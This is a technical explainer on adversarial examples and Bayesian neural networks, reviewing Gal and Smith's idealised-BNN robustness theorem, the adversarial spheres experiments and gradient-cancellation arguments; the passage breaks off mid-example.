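# Can Bayesian neural networks with Gaussian-process-like priors be immune to adversarial examples?

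## Background: adversarial examples, Bayesian networks and two kinds of uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, an attacker uses the model to calculate an invisibly small change to every pixel of a photograph. A neural network that recognised the original then puts the altered copy in a different class, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defences since the discovery in 2013, and attackers have broken a large share of them.

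A Bayesian neural network (BNN) looks like a natural defence against adversarial examples. An ordinary network has one fixed setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A BNN has a probability distribution over weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Where the training data do not settle what the weights should be, networks drawn from the distribution disagree, and the averaged prediction is uncertain. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an idealised BNN has no adversarial examples under certain conditions. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, later broke every BNN they tested with fairly simple attacks. Both results can be true, since the theorem concerns an idealised model and the attacks were on working ones. It remains open whether the idealised model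 is coherent and whether any BNN that can be built comes close to it. Much of the debate concerns Gaussian processes, the statistical models that BNNs approach as they become very wide, because their uncertainty can be calculated exactly in some settings.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Definitions of adversarial examples vary in ways that matter here. Feng and colleagues define one as an input that is indistinguishable from a natural one under some distance measure and that the classifier gets wrong. Gal and Smith's definition is stricter about confidence, requiring the model to assign the original and altered inputs to different classes, each with high probability (above 1 − ε, typically with ε = 0.1). Their definition is also broader in that the alteration may be plainly visible, and it includes meaningless "garbage" images, far from all training data, that the model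 classifies with confidence.

If a model gives an altered 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 1, the altered image is an adversarial example under Feng and colleagues' definition but not under Gal and Smith's. Under Gal and Smith's stricter definition, a model can be immune even if its best guess is wrong for every altered input, as long as it is never confident about those inputs.

An attack needs a limit on how much it may change the input, and two measures of that change are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. If each of $n$ pixel values may change by up to $b$, the ℓ2 norm can reach $b\sqrt{n}$. MNIST images are handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, so the usual limit of 0.3 per pixel allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. CIFAR-10 images are small colour photographs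 with 3,072 values each, so the usual limit of 8/255 per value allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74.

This adding-up of small changes is also the classic explanation of why attacks work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every pixel by $b$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $b\,m\,n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change per pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects mostly cancel out.

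Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats a neural network as linear near the input. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full $b$ in the direction that raises the loss. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on MNIST, with $b$ = 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

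Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger, iterative version. The attacker takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the true label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set. FGSM is the special case of one step with $\alpha = b$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The evidence is empirical, and such a search could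 still miss a rare isolated peak.

### From a prior over weights to an averaged prediction

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a distribution $p(w)$ over the weights before any data arrive, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ then turn the prior into a posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)$, which favours weights that explain the data well. To classify a new input $x$, the BNN averages the outputs of all networks in the posterior:

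$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw$$

An attacker has to make this averaged prediction wrong. PGD applies directly, because the attacker can compute the loss of the averaged prediction and follow its gradient.

Ordinary training, by contrast, ends with a single set of weights, which defines a single function. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, described how such a function can keep rising as it leaves the training data, so that the final step, which converts outputs into probabilities, gives a value near 1 even for an input unlike anything in the training set. If many functions fit the data equally well but diverge away from it, their average is far less extreme.

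For a neural network the integral has no closed form, so practitioners approximate it. The names of three methods recur throughout the literature:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sample networks from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over its landscape. It is exact in the limit of a long enough run, which makes it the reference method, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, put the price of one sample at up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and ran it on 512 specialised processors.
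- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. It is much cheaper, and it generally misses the true posterior if the family is too simple to contain it.
- Monte Carlo dropout, the method of Gal and Ghahramani, is a very cheap form of variational inference. Dropout switches off random units during training; here it stays on at prediction time, and the user averages several random passes through the network.

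### Gaussian processes and very wide networks

Individual weights mean little by themselves. A prior over weights matters because it implies a prior over functions, and a Gaussian process (GP) describes such a prior directly. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the standard treatment: a GP is a collection of random variables, here the values of a function at different inputs, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. With the mean set to zero, everything depends on the kernel $k(x, x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The best-known choice is the RBF kernel, also called the squared exponential:

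$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The lengthscale $\ell$ is roughly how far an input must move before the function can change much. The function has nearly equal values at inputs much closer together than $\ell$, and almost independent values at inputs several lengthscales apart.

The chapter *Regression* in the same book offers a helpful picture of the posterior: draw functions from the prior and throw away all those that disagree with the observations. For a GP one can do this with a formula. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ the observed values and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The posterior mean and variance at $x_*$ are

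$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The observed values $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the variance, so once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, a GP's uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie.

An RBF kernel guarantees uncertainty far from the data, but how far depends on the lengthscale $\ell$. Suppose there is a single noise-free training point and the prior variance is 1. At distance $d$ from that point, the variance is $1 - \exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$, which is 0.22 at half a lengthscale, 0.63 at one lengthscale and 0.98 at two. The MNIST attacker can move an input by up to 8.4. Moving it the full distance raises the variance to 63% of its prior value if the lengthscale is 8.4, but to only 1% if the lengthscale is 84.

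In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a BNN with one hidden layer tends to a GP as the layer grows wider. The network's output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units, and under the prior these contributions are independent and identically distributed. If the variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the number of units, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian in the limit. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a GP.

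Results for deeper networks came later. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, took the layers to infinite width one at a time, so that each layer's output is a GP whose kernel is computed from the previous layer's kernel. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result for layers that widen together, under a mild condition on the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) that all common choices meet. The review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) lists extensions to convolutional and attention networks.

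These results concern the prior, but predictions come from the posterior. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved that the exact BNN posterior also converges to the GP posterior.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to networks of ordinary width. Gal and Ghahramani warned that a limit argument does not easily transfer a GP's properties to finite networks. Matthews and colleagues compared GPs and finite BNNs directly, using high-quality sampling for the BNNs, and found close agreement on five of six datasets. All six were small because the sampling required so much computation. The limiting GP also does not generally have an RBF kernel. Its kernel depends on the activation function, and common activations lead to kernels that behave differently from the RBF kernel away from the data.

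One more step connects GPs to adversarial examples, since the formulas above are for predicting numbers and an attacker wants to change a class. A GP classifier passes the function value $f(x)$ through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The posterior is then no longer exactly Gaussian, but Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used a Gaussian approximation that gives a simple answer. If $f(x)$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability of class 1 is

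$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Take $\mu = 3$. With no variance the probability is 0.999. With a variance of 24 it falls to 0.73, although the mean has not moved. In this way, uncertainty about the function drags a confident prediction back towards one half.

### Two reasons for a prediction of 0.5

A classifier has aleatoric uncertainty when the input itself is ambiguous. For example, some handwritten digits could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not change that. A classifier has epistemic uncertainty when it has seen nothing like the input, so its training data do not determine the answer. The Bayesian defence depends on epistemic uncertainty.

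The usual way to separate the two starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ the entropy is $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\,H[y \mid x, w]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(w; y \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

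The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the weights and the label, which measures how much we expect to learn about the weights from being told the correct label for $x$. Houlsby and colleagues used it to choose which examples to label next. They interpreted it as disagreement, because it is large when each setting of the weights gives a confident prediction but different settings predict different labels.

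Two cases with the same average prediction show the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose every network in the posterior gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, as might happen with an ambiguous digit. The total entropy and the entropy of each network are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. Now suppose half of the networks give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, as might happen with an unfamiliar input. The average and the total entropy are the same as before, but each network has an entropy of only $h(0.95) \approx 0.29$ bits. The remaining 0.71 bits are mutual information. A filter based on total entropy would reject both inputs, while one based on mutual information would reject only the unfamiliar input.

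Smith and Gal, who also proved the theorem, pointed out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) that when an attack produces a confident error, it also removes the epistemic uncertainty that would have flagged it. This is because mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, can never exceed the total entropy. If an attack drives the averaged prediction to 0.99, the total entropy is 0.08 bits, and the epistemic uncertainty cannot be higher than that. The defence works only if the models in the posterior disagree enough to keep the averaged prediction from becoming confident.

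Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee that disagreement. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, imagined a model with just two candidate functions that differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even far from the data. A BNN has vastly more candidates, and many of them can fit the same training set. When Gal and Smith drew functions from a BNN on a toy problem, all of them matched the training points but took rather arbitrary values elsewhere, where their average was close to uniform. Smith and Gal also hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the set of natural images, in regions where the data do little to constrain the model. If both the toy result and this hypothesis hold for real images, an attacker has to move away from the data to find an error, and the networks disagree there.

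## The argument that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

When Gal and Smith wrote their proof, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples lie only where data are sparse. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had used genetic algorithms to produce garbage images that networks classified with confidence, and hypothesised that such images have a very low probability under the distribution of natural images. If so, a model that estimated this probability could detect them, although Nguyen and colleagues doubted that such models would work for complex images. In 2018 Yingzhen Li tried a model of this kind on MNIST, and it detected adversarial examples made by following gradients.

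*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample. Its artificial dataset consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. The data cover both spheres uniformly, so neither has a sparse region. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points. The network was then attacked with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so that every altered point still belonged to its class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

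The geometry of high dimensions allows errors to be both this rare and this close. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model that classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

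Li's result is compatible with the spheres example if we distinguish the density of the data distribution from the distance to the training points. Every point on a sphere has the same density, but in 500 dimensions almost every point is far from all the training points. Even with 25 million random training points on the inner sphere, a typical new point would be about 1.2 away from the nearest one. A model that is uncertain far from its training points would therefore be uncertain about the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found, but it would be just as uncertain about nearly every other point on the spheres. Gal and Smith's idealised model avoids this because it also has the symmetries of the data built in.

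### Definitions and assumptions

The proof concerns a two-class classifier that outputs the probability of class 1, which changes continuously with the input. Gal and Smith count both altered inputs and garbage inputs as adversarial examples, and the network trained on the spheres had both kinds. Besides errors on the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues found points more than 2 units from the centre, well outside both spheres, that the network confidently placed on the inner sphere.

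Gal and Smith make two assumptions about the data:

- No training input has both labels. If the same image appeared once as a 1 and once as a 7, no network could fit both labels perfectly.
- There is a set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations that never change the label. For photographs it might contain shifts and slight deformations. For the spheres it contains all rotations about the centre.

They then enlarge the training set by applying every transformation in $\mathcal{T}$ to every training input and keeping the original label. This augmented set may be infinite. For the spheres, one training point from each sphere is enough, because rotating it in every possible way produces the whole sphere.

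The enlargement is a device in the proof, and nobody has to generate the extra inputs. A real model would achieve the same effect with an architecture (or, for a GP, a kernel) that treats an input and its transformed copies alike. Gal and Smith include the enlargement so that the model can generalise. Without it, they write, an idealised BNN would classify the finite training set correctly and output "don't know" everywhere else. They also point out that earlier work on robustness guarantees made a stronger assumption than theirs by requiring every possible input to have a correct label. An all-black image, for example, has no sensible class.

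An idealised network is one that outputs exactly 1 for every input labelled 1 in the augmented training set, and exactly 0 for every input labelled 0. If we average the outputs of such networks over a probability distribution on their weights, the result is also exactly 1 or 0 on the augmented training set, since all the networks agree there. The total entropy and the mutual information are therefore both zero at those inputs.

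### The proof

The first step is a lemma about what happens close to the training data. Take a training input $x_i$ with label 1, where the averaged prediction is exactly 1. Because the averaged prediction is continuous, it cannot drop below $1 - \varepsilon$ immediately. So there is some distance $\delta_i > 0$ such that

$$p(x) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|x - x_i\| < \delta_i$$

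The same reasoning works for label 0, with $p(x) < \varepsilon$. Every input in the augmented training set therefore has a training ball in which the model confidently predicts that input's label.

The lemma does not specify the size of the ball. If the averaged probability can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the radius is at least $\varepsilon/L$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this lower bound is 2 when $L = 0.05$ and 0.02 when $L = 5$. Still, Gal and Smith note that the lemma is enough to refute an early suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered among all images as densely as the rational numbers are among the reals. If they were, every ball, however small, would contain some.

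The next step is a definition, and most of the weight of the argument rests on it. Let $B$ be the union of all the training balls. An idealised BNN is an average of idealised networks whose epistemic uncertainty satisfies

$$I(w; y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) > h(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside } B$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.47 bits. If each network in the posterior is completely certain of its own answer, this means that more than 10% of them must disagree with the majority.

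The theorem now follows by looking at the two places where an input can be:

1. If $x$ is outside $B$, its mutual information is above $h(\varepsilon)$. Total entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so $h(p(x)) > h(\varepsilon)$. Entropy is highest at 0.5 and falls symmetrically on both sides, so $p(x)$ must be between $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$. The model is not confident about $x$, which means that $x$ cannot be an adversarial example of either kind.
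2. If $x$ is inside $B$, it is in the training ball of some input $x_i$, and the model confidently gives it the label of $x_i$. An attacker who starts from $x_i$ and stays inside its ball has not changed the class.

This conclusion does not depend on how the attacker searches, so a better optimiser would not help. It also covers changes of any size, whereas most work on robustness concerns changes below a fixed size. Gal and Smith add that the proof extends easily to more than two classes, and that one can relax the assumption of unambiguous data by using mutual information instead of total entropy.

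The definition is stricter than the conclusion requires. Suppose half of the networks give class 1 a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.2. The averaged prediction is 0.5, so the model makes no confident error. But each network's entropy is 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information, so the model doesn't meet the definition.

The same thing can happen with a GP classifier that uses the curve $\Phi$ to turn function values into probabilities. Suppose the function value has mean 0 and variance 1 far from the data. Then $\Phi(f(x))$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the mutual information is again 0.28 bits. Moving further from the data will not raise it to 0.47. To meet the definition for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prior variance has to be above about 2.8.

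Neither case requires the model to be Bayesian. Gal and Smith say that an idealised radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near fixed centres, would also be robust if its output returned to 0.5 quickly enough as inputs move away from the data. The argument fails for ordinary deep classifiers because their training loss penalises only wrong answers on the training data and does not push the output towards 0.5 elsewhere.

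### The two conditions on the spheres

The symmetry of the spheres is known exactly, so it is easy to see what the idealised model gains from each of its two properties, built-in symmetry and uncertainty away from the data.

- A plain network has neither property. It makes confident errors on the spheres and also gives confident answers far away from them.
- A rotation-invariant network with a single setting of its weights can depend only on a point's distance from the centre. If it classifies one point on each sphere correctly, it classifies all of them correctly, and Gilmer and colleagues' attack along the sphere cannot succeed. But the training data tell it nothing about a point at distance 5, where it may still be confident.
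- A BNN without the invariance is uncertain away from its training points. That protects it from confident errors, at the price of being uncertain about almost every valid new point.
- A BNN with the invariance is confident on both spheres and in a thin shell around each, and uncertain everywhere else. This is the idealised BNN of the theorem.

Without the invariance, a BNN could be immune to adversarial examples on the spheres but almost useless as a classifier. A training ball around a point on the inner sphere must have a radius below 0.3, or it would reach the outer sphere and the model would confidently mislabel points there. Yet among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, no two were closer than 1.25. If these were the training set, practically no new point would fall inside a training ball.

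The nearest-neighbour rule, which is neither Bayesian nor a neural network, gives a new point the label of the closest training point. It does badly on this task in high dimensions. Two random directions in 500 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a new point on the outer sphere is typically $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.64$ away from a training point on the inner sphere and $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 1.84$ away from one on its own sphere. Unless the training set is extremely large, the rule will therefore label nearly every outer-sphere point as inner. If it answered only when the closest training point was very near, it would avoid these errors but have the same low coverage as the BNN without the invariance.

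Gilmer and colleagues found some evidence that a suitable architecture can learn the symmetry from data alone. They trained a network with quadratic units, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid around the centre. With 50 million training points, it learned a boundary that separates the spheres perfectly, so it had no adversarial examples on them. With one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and the network had adversarial examples. A rotation-invariant model could solve the same problem with one training point from each sphere.

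### Gal and Smith's own caveats

Gal and Smith showed that any model that fits their definition of an idealised BNN has no adversarial examples, but they said explicitly that they had not proved such a model exists. They treated whether real BNNs come close to the ideal as a question for experiments. Whether a continuous model can satisfy all the conditions at once is a separate mathematical question.

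They also said that the definition cannot hold for every architecture, because uncertainty has to rise fast enough as an input leaves the training balls. Even a GP's uncertainty may grow too slowly or not at all, depending on the kernel and its settings. Their favourable example is a BNN with one hidden layer and sine activations, which tends to a GP with an RBF kernel as the layer gets wider. They guessed that how quickly a BNN's output can change is related to how quickly its uncertainty rises, but they did not derive a relation.

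For ordinary networks, the confident region does not resemble a set of small balls around the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability of a chosen class passed 0.9, the same threshold as Gal and Smith's with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They then measured the region's dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the samples varied substantially. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. A region that extends in nearly every direction will pass close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those whose confident regions had fewer dimensions resisted attacks better. This fits the idea that a robust model has to be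 confident only close to the data, though it does not show whether Bayesian averaging would achieve that.

Checking the conditions for a real model is hard too. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) objected in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that one would have to verify that the BNN's architecture is invariant under all the symmetries of the data. We can list those symmetries for the spheres, but nobody knows the full list for photographs of cats and dogs.

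Lewis Smith later became more pessimistic about standard architectures. Smith's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, supervised by Gal, has a chapter on idealised BNNs in a part called "Drawbacks of the Weight-Space Approach". According to the thesis abstract, Bayesian methods improve significantly on ordinary networks near the data, but standard architectures have a structural bias towards confident predictions far from it. Smith therefore turned to models with a GP-like final layer, which return to the prior as an input moves away from a set of reference points.

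### An experiment with known image density

Gal and Smith wanted to test the argument on images under near-ideal conditions. The true density of natural images is unknown, so it is impossible to tell how far an altered image is from the data distribution. To get around this, they made their own dataset, Manifold MNIST.

They started with a variational auto-encoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image to a few numbers and the other turns them back into an image. Theirs compressed each MNIST image to two numbers, which gave its position on a plane. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian bump on each, and added up the bumps for each class. This gave a density on the plane with an exact formula. They drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into images to make the training set. They could then estimate the density of any image, including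 an altered one, by averaging over points on the plane that might have produced it.

First they attacked an ordinary convolutional network with a fast gradient method. As the attack proceeded, the density of the images fell on average, even while the altered images still looked like the originals, and the network's accuracy fell too. In this setting, adversarial examples lie where data are sparse, as Nguyen and colleagues had proposed.

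They next trained a BNN with the same type of architecture, using HMC to sample from its posterior. To see where it was uncertain, they decoded each point on a regular grid over the plane into an image and computed the mutual information. Mutual information rose as the density fell, and the correlation was strong. Although the BNN was trained only to classify digits, not to estimate a density, the disagreement among its posterior samples indicated whether an image resembled the training data.

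In the last test, Gal and Smith attacked the BNN itself with the momentum iterative method, which resembles PGD but carries over part of its direction from earlier steps. The method had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks and was known to work against ensembles of networks. They drew a new network from the posterior for every gradient. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

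| Largest change allowed | Model | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack | Entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | BNN with HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary network | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | BNN with HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary network | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack was far more effective than noise against the ordinary network, but only slightly more effective against the BNN, by 4 percentage points at the smaller size and 9 at the larger. The entropies matter as much, because Gal and Smith's definition concerns confident errors. At size 0.2, the ordinary network misclassified nearly every image with near certainty (an entropy of 0.03), while the BNN's entropy rose to 0.59. The table counts every changed label, including those where the BNN was uncertain, so the share of confident errors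 may well be below 32%.

Random noise of size 0.2 changed 23% of the BNN's labels but only 3% of the ordinary network's. The BNN therefore did not reliably keep the right answer under perturbation, but it did become less certain on average. The theorem guarantees only this loss of certainty outside the training balls.

I would not read too much into the attack figures, for a few reasons.

The attacker followed the gradient of one randomly drawn network at a time, which is noisier than the gradient of the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues later attacked the averaged prediction and succeeded against BNNs trained with HMC. The dataset is also unusually easy to cover because its 5,000 images densely fill a two-dimensional plane. The BNN could therefore generalise without any built-in symmetry, which it could not have done in 500 dimensions.

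Gal and Smith state that Manifold MNIST also violates one of the theorem's assumptions. The bumps for different digits overlap, so some images could belong to either class. The experiment therefore shows how a nearly exact BNN behaved on fairly simple images, and is not a direct test of the theorem. Gal and Smith took the result as a sign that better approximate inference could make real classifiers more robust, since dropout, which needs less computation, left regions where the uncertainty was too low.

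### Bayesian inference on the spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested Bayesian inference on the spheres themselves, where the labels are never ambiguous, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. They kept the 500 dimensions but used only 1,000 training points. Their model, much simpler than a neural network, squares each coordinate, multiplies each square by its own weight, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Its decision boundary can be an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, and it separates the spheres perfectly if the weights are equal and the boundary has the right radius.

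The network had so few weights that Bekasov and Murray could sample accurately from the posterior with slice sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. They compared this with methods that need less computation, using 1,000 samples or models for each ensemble. The attacker searched the whole sphere for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class. Bekasov and Murray then built a second ensemble in the same way and measured its error at the points the attacker had found using the first.

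| Method | Average probability of the correct class on new points | Highest probability of the wrong class | Same points, second ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, prior that allows for symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

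The model with a single setting of its weights had an error rate below 1 in 100,000 on new points, yet the attacker found a point where it gave the wrong class a probability of 0.999. With MCMC the worst case was 0.558. This is an error, since the wrong class is the more likely one, but it is not an adversarial example by Gal and Smith's definition, because 0.558 is far below 0.9. The drop to 0.205 with a second ensemble suggests that the attacker had partly exploited accidents of the particular 1,000 samples. It does not rule out a worse point for the exact posterior, because nobody searched for one against the second ensemble.

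The last row concerns the role of symmetry. Bekasov and Murray changed the prior so that all the weights could share a common mean, which the model learned from the data. This prior allows for a spherical boundary without imposing one. Average confidence on new points returned to 1.000, while the worst case fell to 0.341, so the attacker no longer found any point that the model got wrong. With the original prior, the model's caution had slightly lowered its confidence on valid points, because not all of them were close to the training data. Allowing for the symmetry improved both figures, as one would expect from Gal and Smith's argument.

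The methods that need less compute failed in different ways. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the best weights. Here the posterior is nearly flat around those weights because many steep boundaries fit the data equally well, so the Gaussian was far too wide and the model was uncertain about everything. Variational inference did surprisingly well, even though it gave almost no probability to the large weights that are closest to the truth. A more flexible version fitted the posterior better but did slightly worse against the attacker, at 0.678.

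The bootstrap ensemble, which trains each model on a random resample of the data, was almost as vulnerable as a single model. Its errors also carried over to the second ensemble, so the attacker had found a weakness in the training method itself. Carbone and colleagues' explanation is that resampling creates variety along the data manifold (the set of valid inputs), while protection requires variety in directions off it. That does not fit this experiment well, because Bekasov and Murray's attacker never left the spheres, so variety along the manifold should have helped.

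The experiment also leaves garbage inputs untested, because the search stayed on the spheres. Feng and colleagues describe the setting as simplified and synthetic, and it involves no neural network. The experiment does show that accurate Bayesian inference can turn a near-certain error into an uncertain one where the data are not sparse, the case that had seemed to count against density-based explanations. Bekasov and Murray expected the choice of prior to matter even more for deep networks on realistic problems, where we do not know the symmetries in advance.

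## A second argument: gradients that cancel in the posterior average

Gal and Smith's argument applies to models that can answer "don't know". Carbone and colleagues looked for a defence that works even if the model must name a class for every input. The FGSM and PGD attacks follow a gradient. If the gradients of the networks in the posterior point in opposite directions, their average may be zero. These attacks then have no direction to follow, even if each network would be easy to fool on its own.

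The 2020 paper presented this as a theorem. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gave a more explicit proof based on GPs. The two papers have the same six authors, and the second appeared in a journal in 2024.

### The setting

Almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a digit. Researchers therefore often assume that valid images fill only a thin surface (the data manifold) inside the space of all possible images. The 2020 theorem assumes the following:

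- The surface is smooth and has fewer dimensions than the input space.
- There are unlimited training data, which cover the whole surface.
- The networks are wide enough to represent any smooth function, and each one has zero loss everywhere on the surface. All networks in the posterior therefore agree there.
- The prior is uninformative, for example uniform or a very wide Gaussian, so that networks that fit equally well get equal weight.
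- The average is over the exact posterior.

Bortolussi and colleagues drop the assumptions of unlimited data and an uninformative prior, but they require the surface to be a linear subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. They put independent Gaussian priors on the weights and let the network's width go to infinity, so that the BNN becomes a GP.

The zero-loss assumption already rules out attacks that stay on the surface, like the one Gilmer and colleagues ran on the spheres, so only attacks that move off the surface remain to be considered.

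### Why one fitted network can be steep off the surface

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the training data do not determine how a network responds to a grey corner. Two networks with identical predictions on all valid digits may respond to it in opposite ways.

The submanifold extension lemma from differential geometry makes this general. Any smooth function on the surface can be extended to the surrounding space, and its slopes perpendicular to the surface can be chosen almost freely. But according to *How to track your tangent space* (2026), limited capacity and regularisation, including the optimiser's implicit regularisation, constrain these slopes in trained networks.

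Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed how large slopes can arise in ordinary training. They studied networks with one hidden layer and data on a linear subspace. Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's input weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. It keeps its random initial value. If a share $a$ of the hidden units is active and a share $q$ of the input dimensions is perpendicular to the data, the perpendicular gradient is, with high probability, at least

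$$\sqrt{\frac{aq}{2}}$$

For $a = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$ this is 0.47. A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation will change the label, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately, under further conditions, that such a perturbation exists. They also found two remedies that shrink the leftover part without Bayesian averaging: starting from smaller random weights and penalizing large weights.

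### A two-dimensional example

Suppose there are two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Let $s$ be the position along the line and $t$ the distance from it, positive on one side and negative on the other. Consider fitted functions of the form

$$f_a(s, t) = g(s) + a\,t$$

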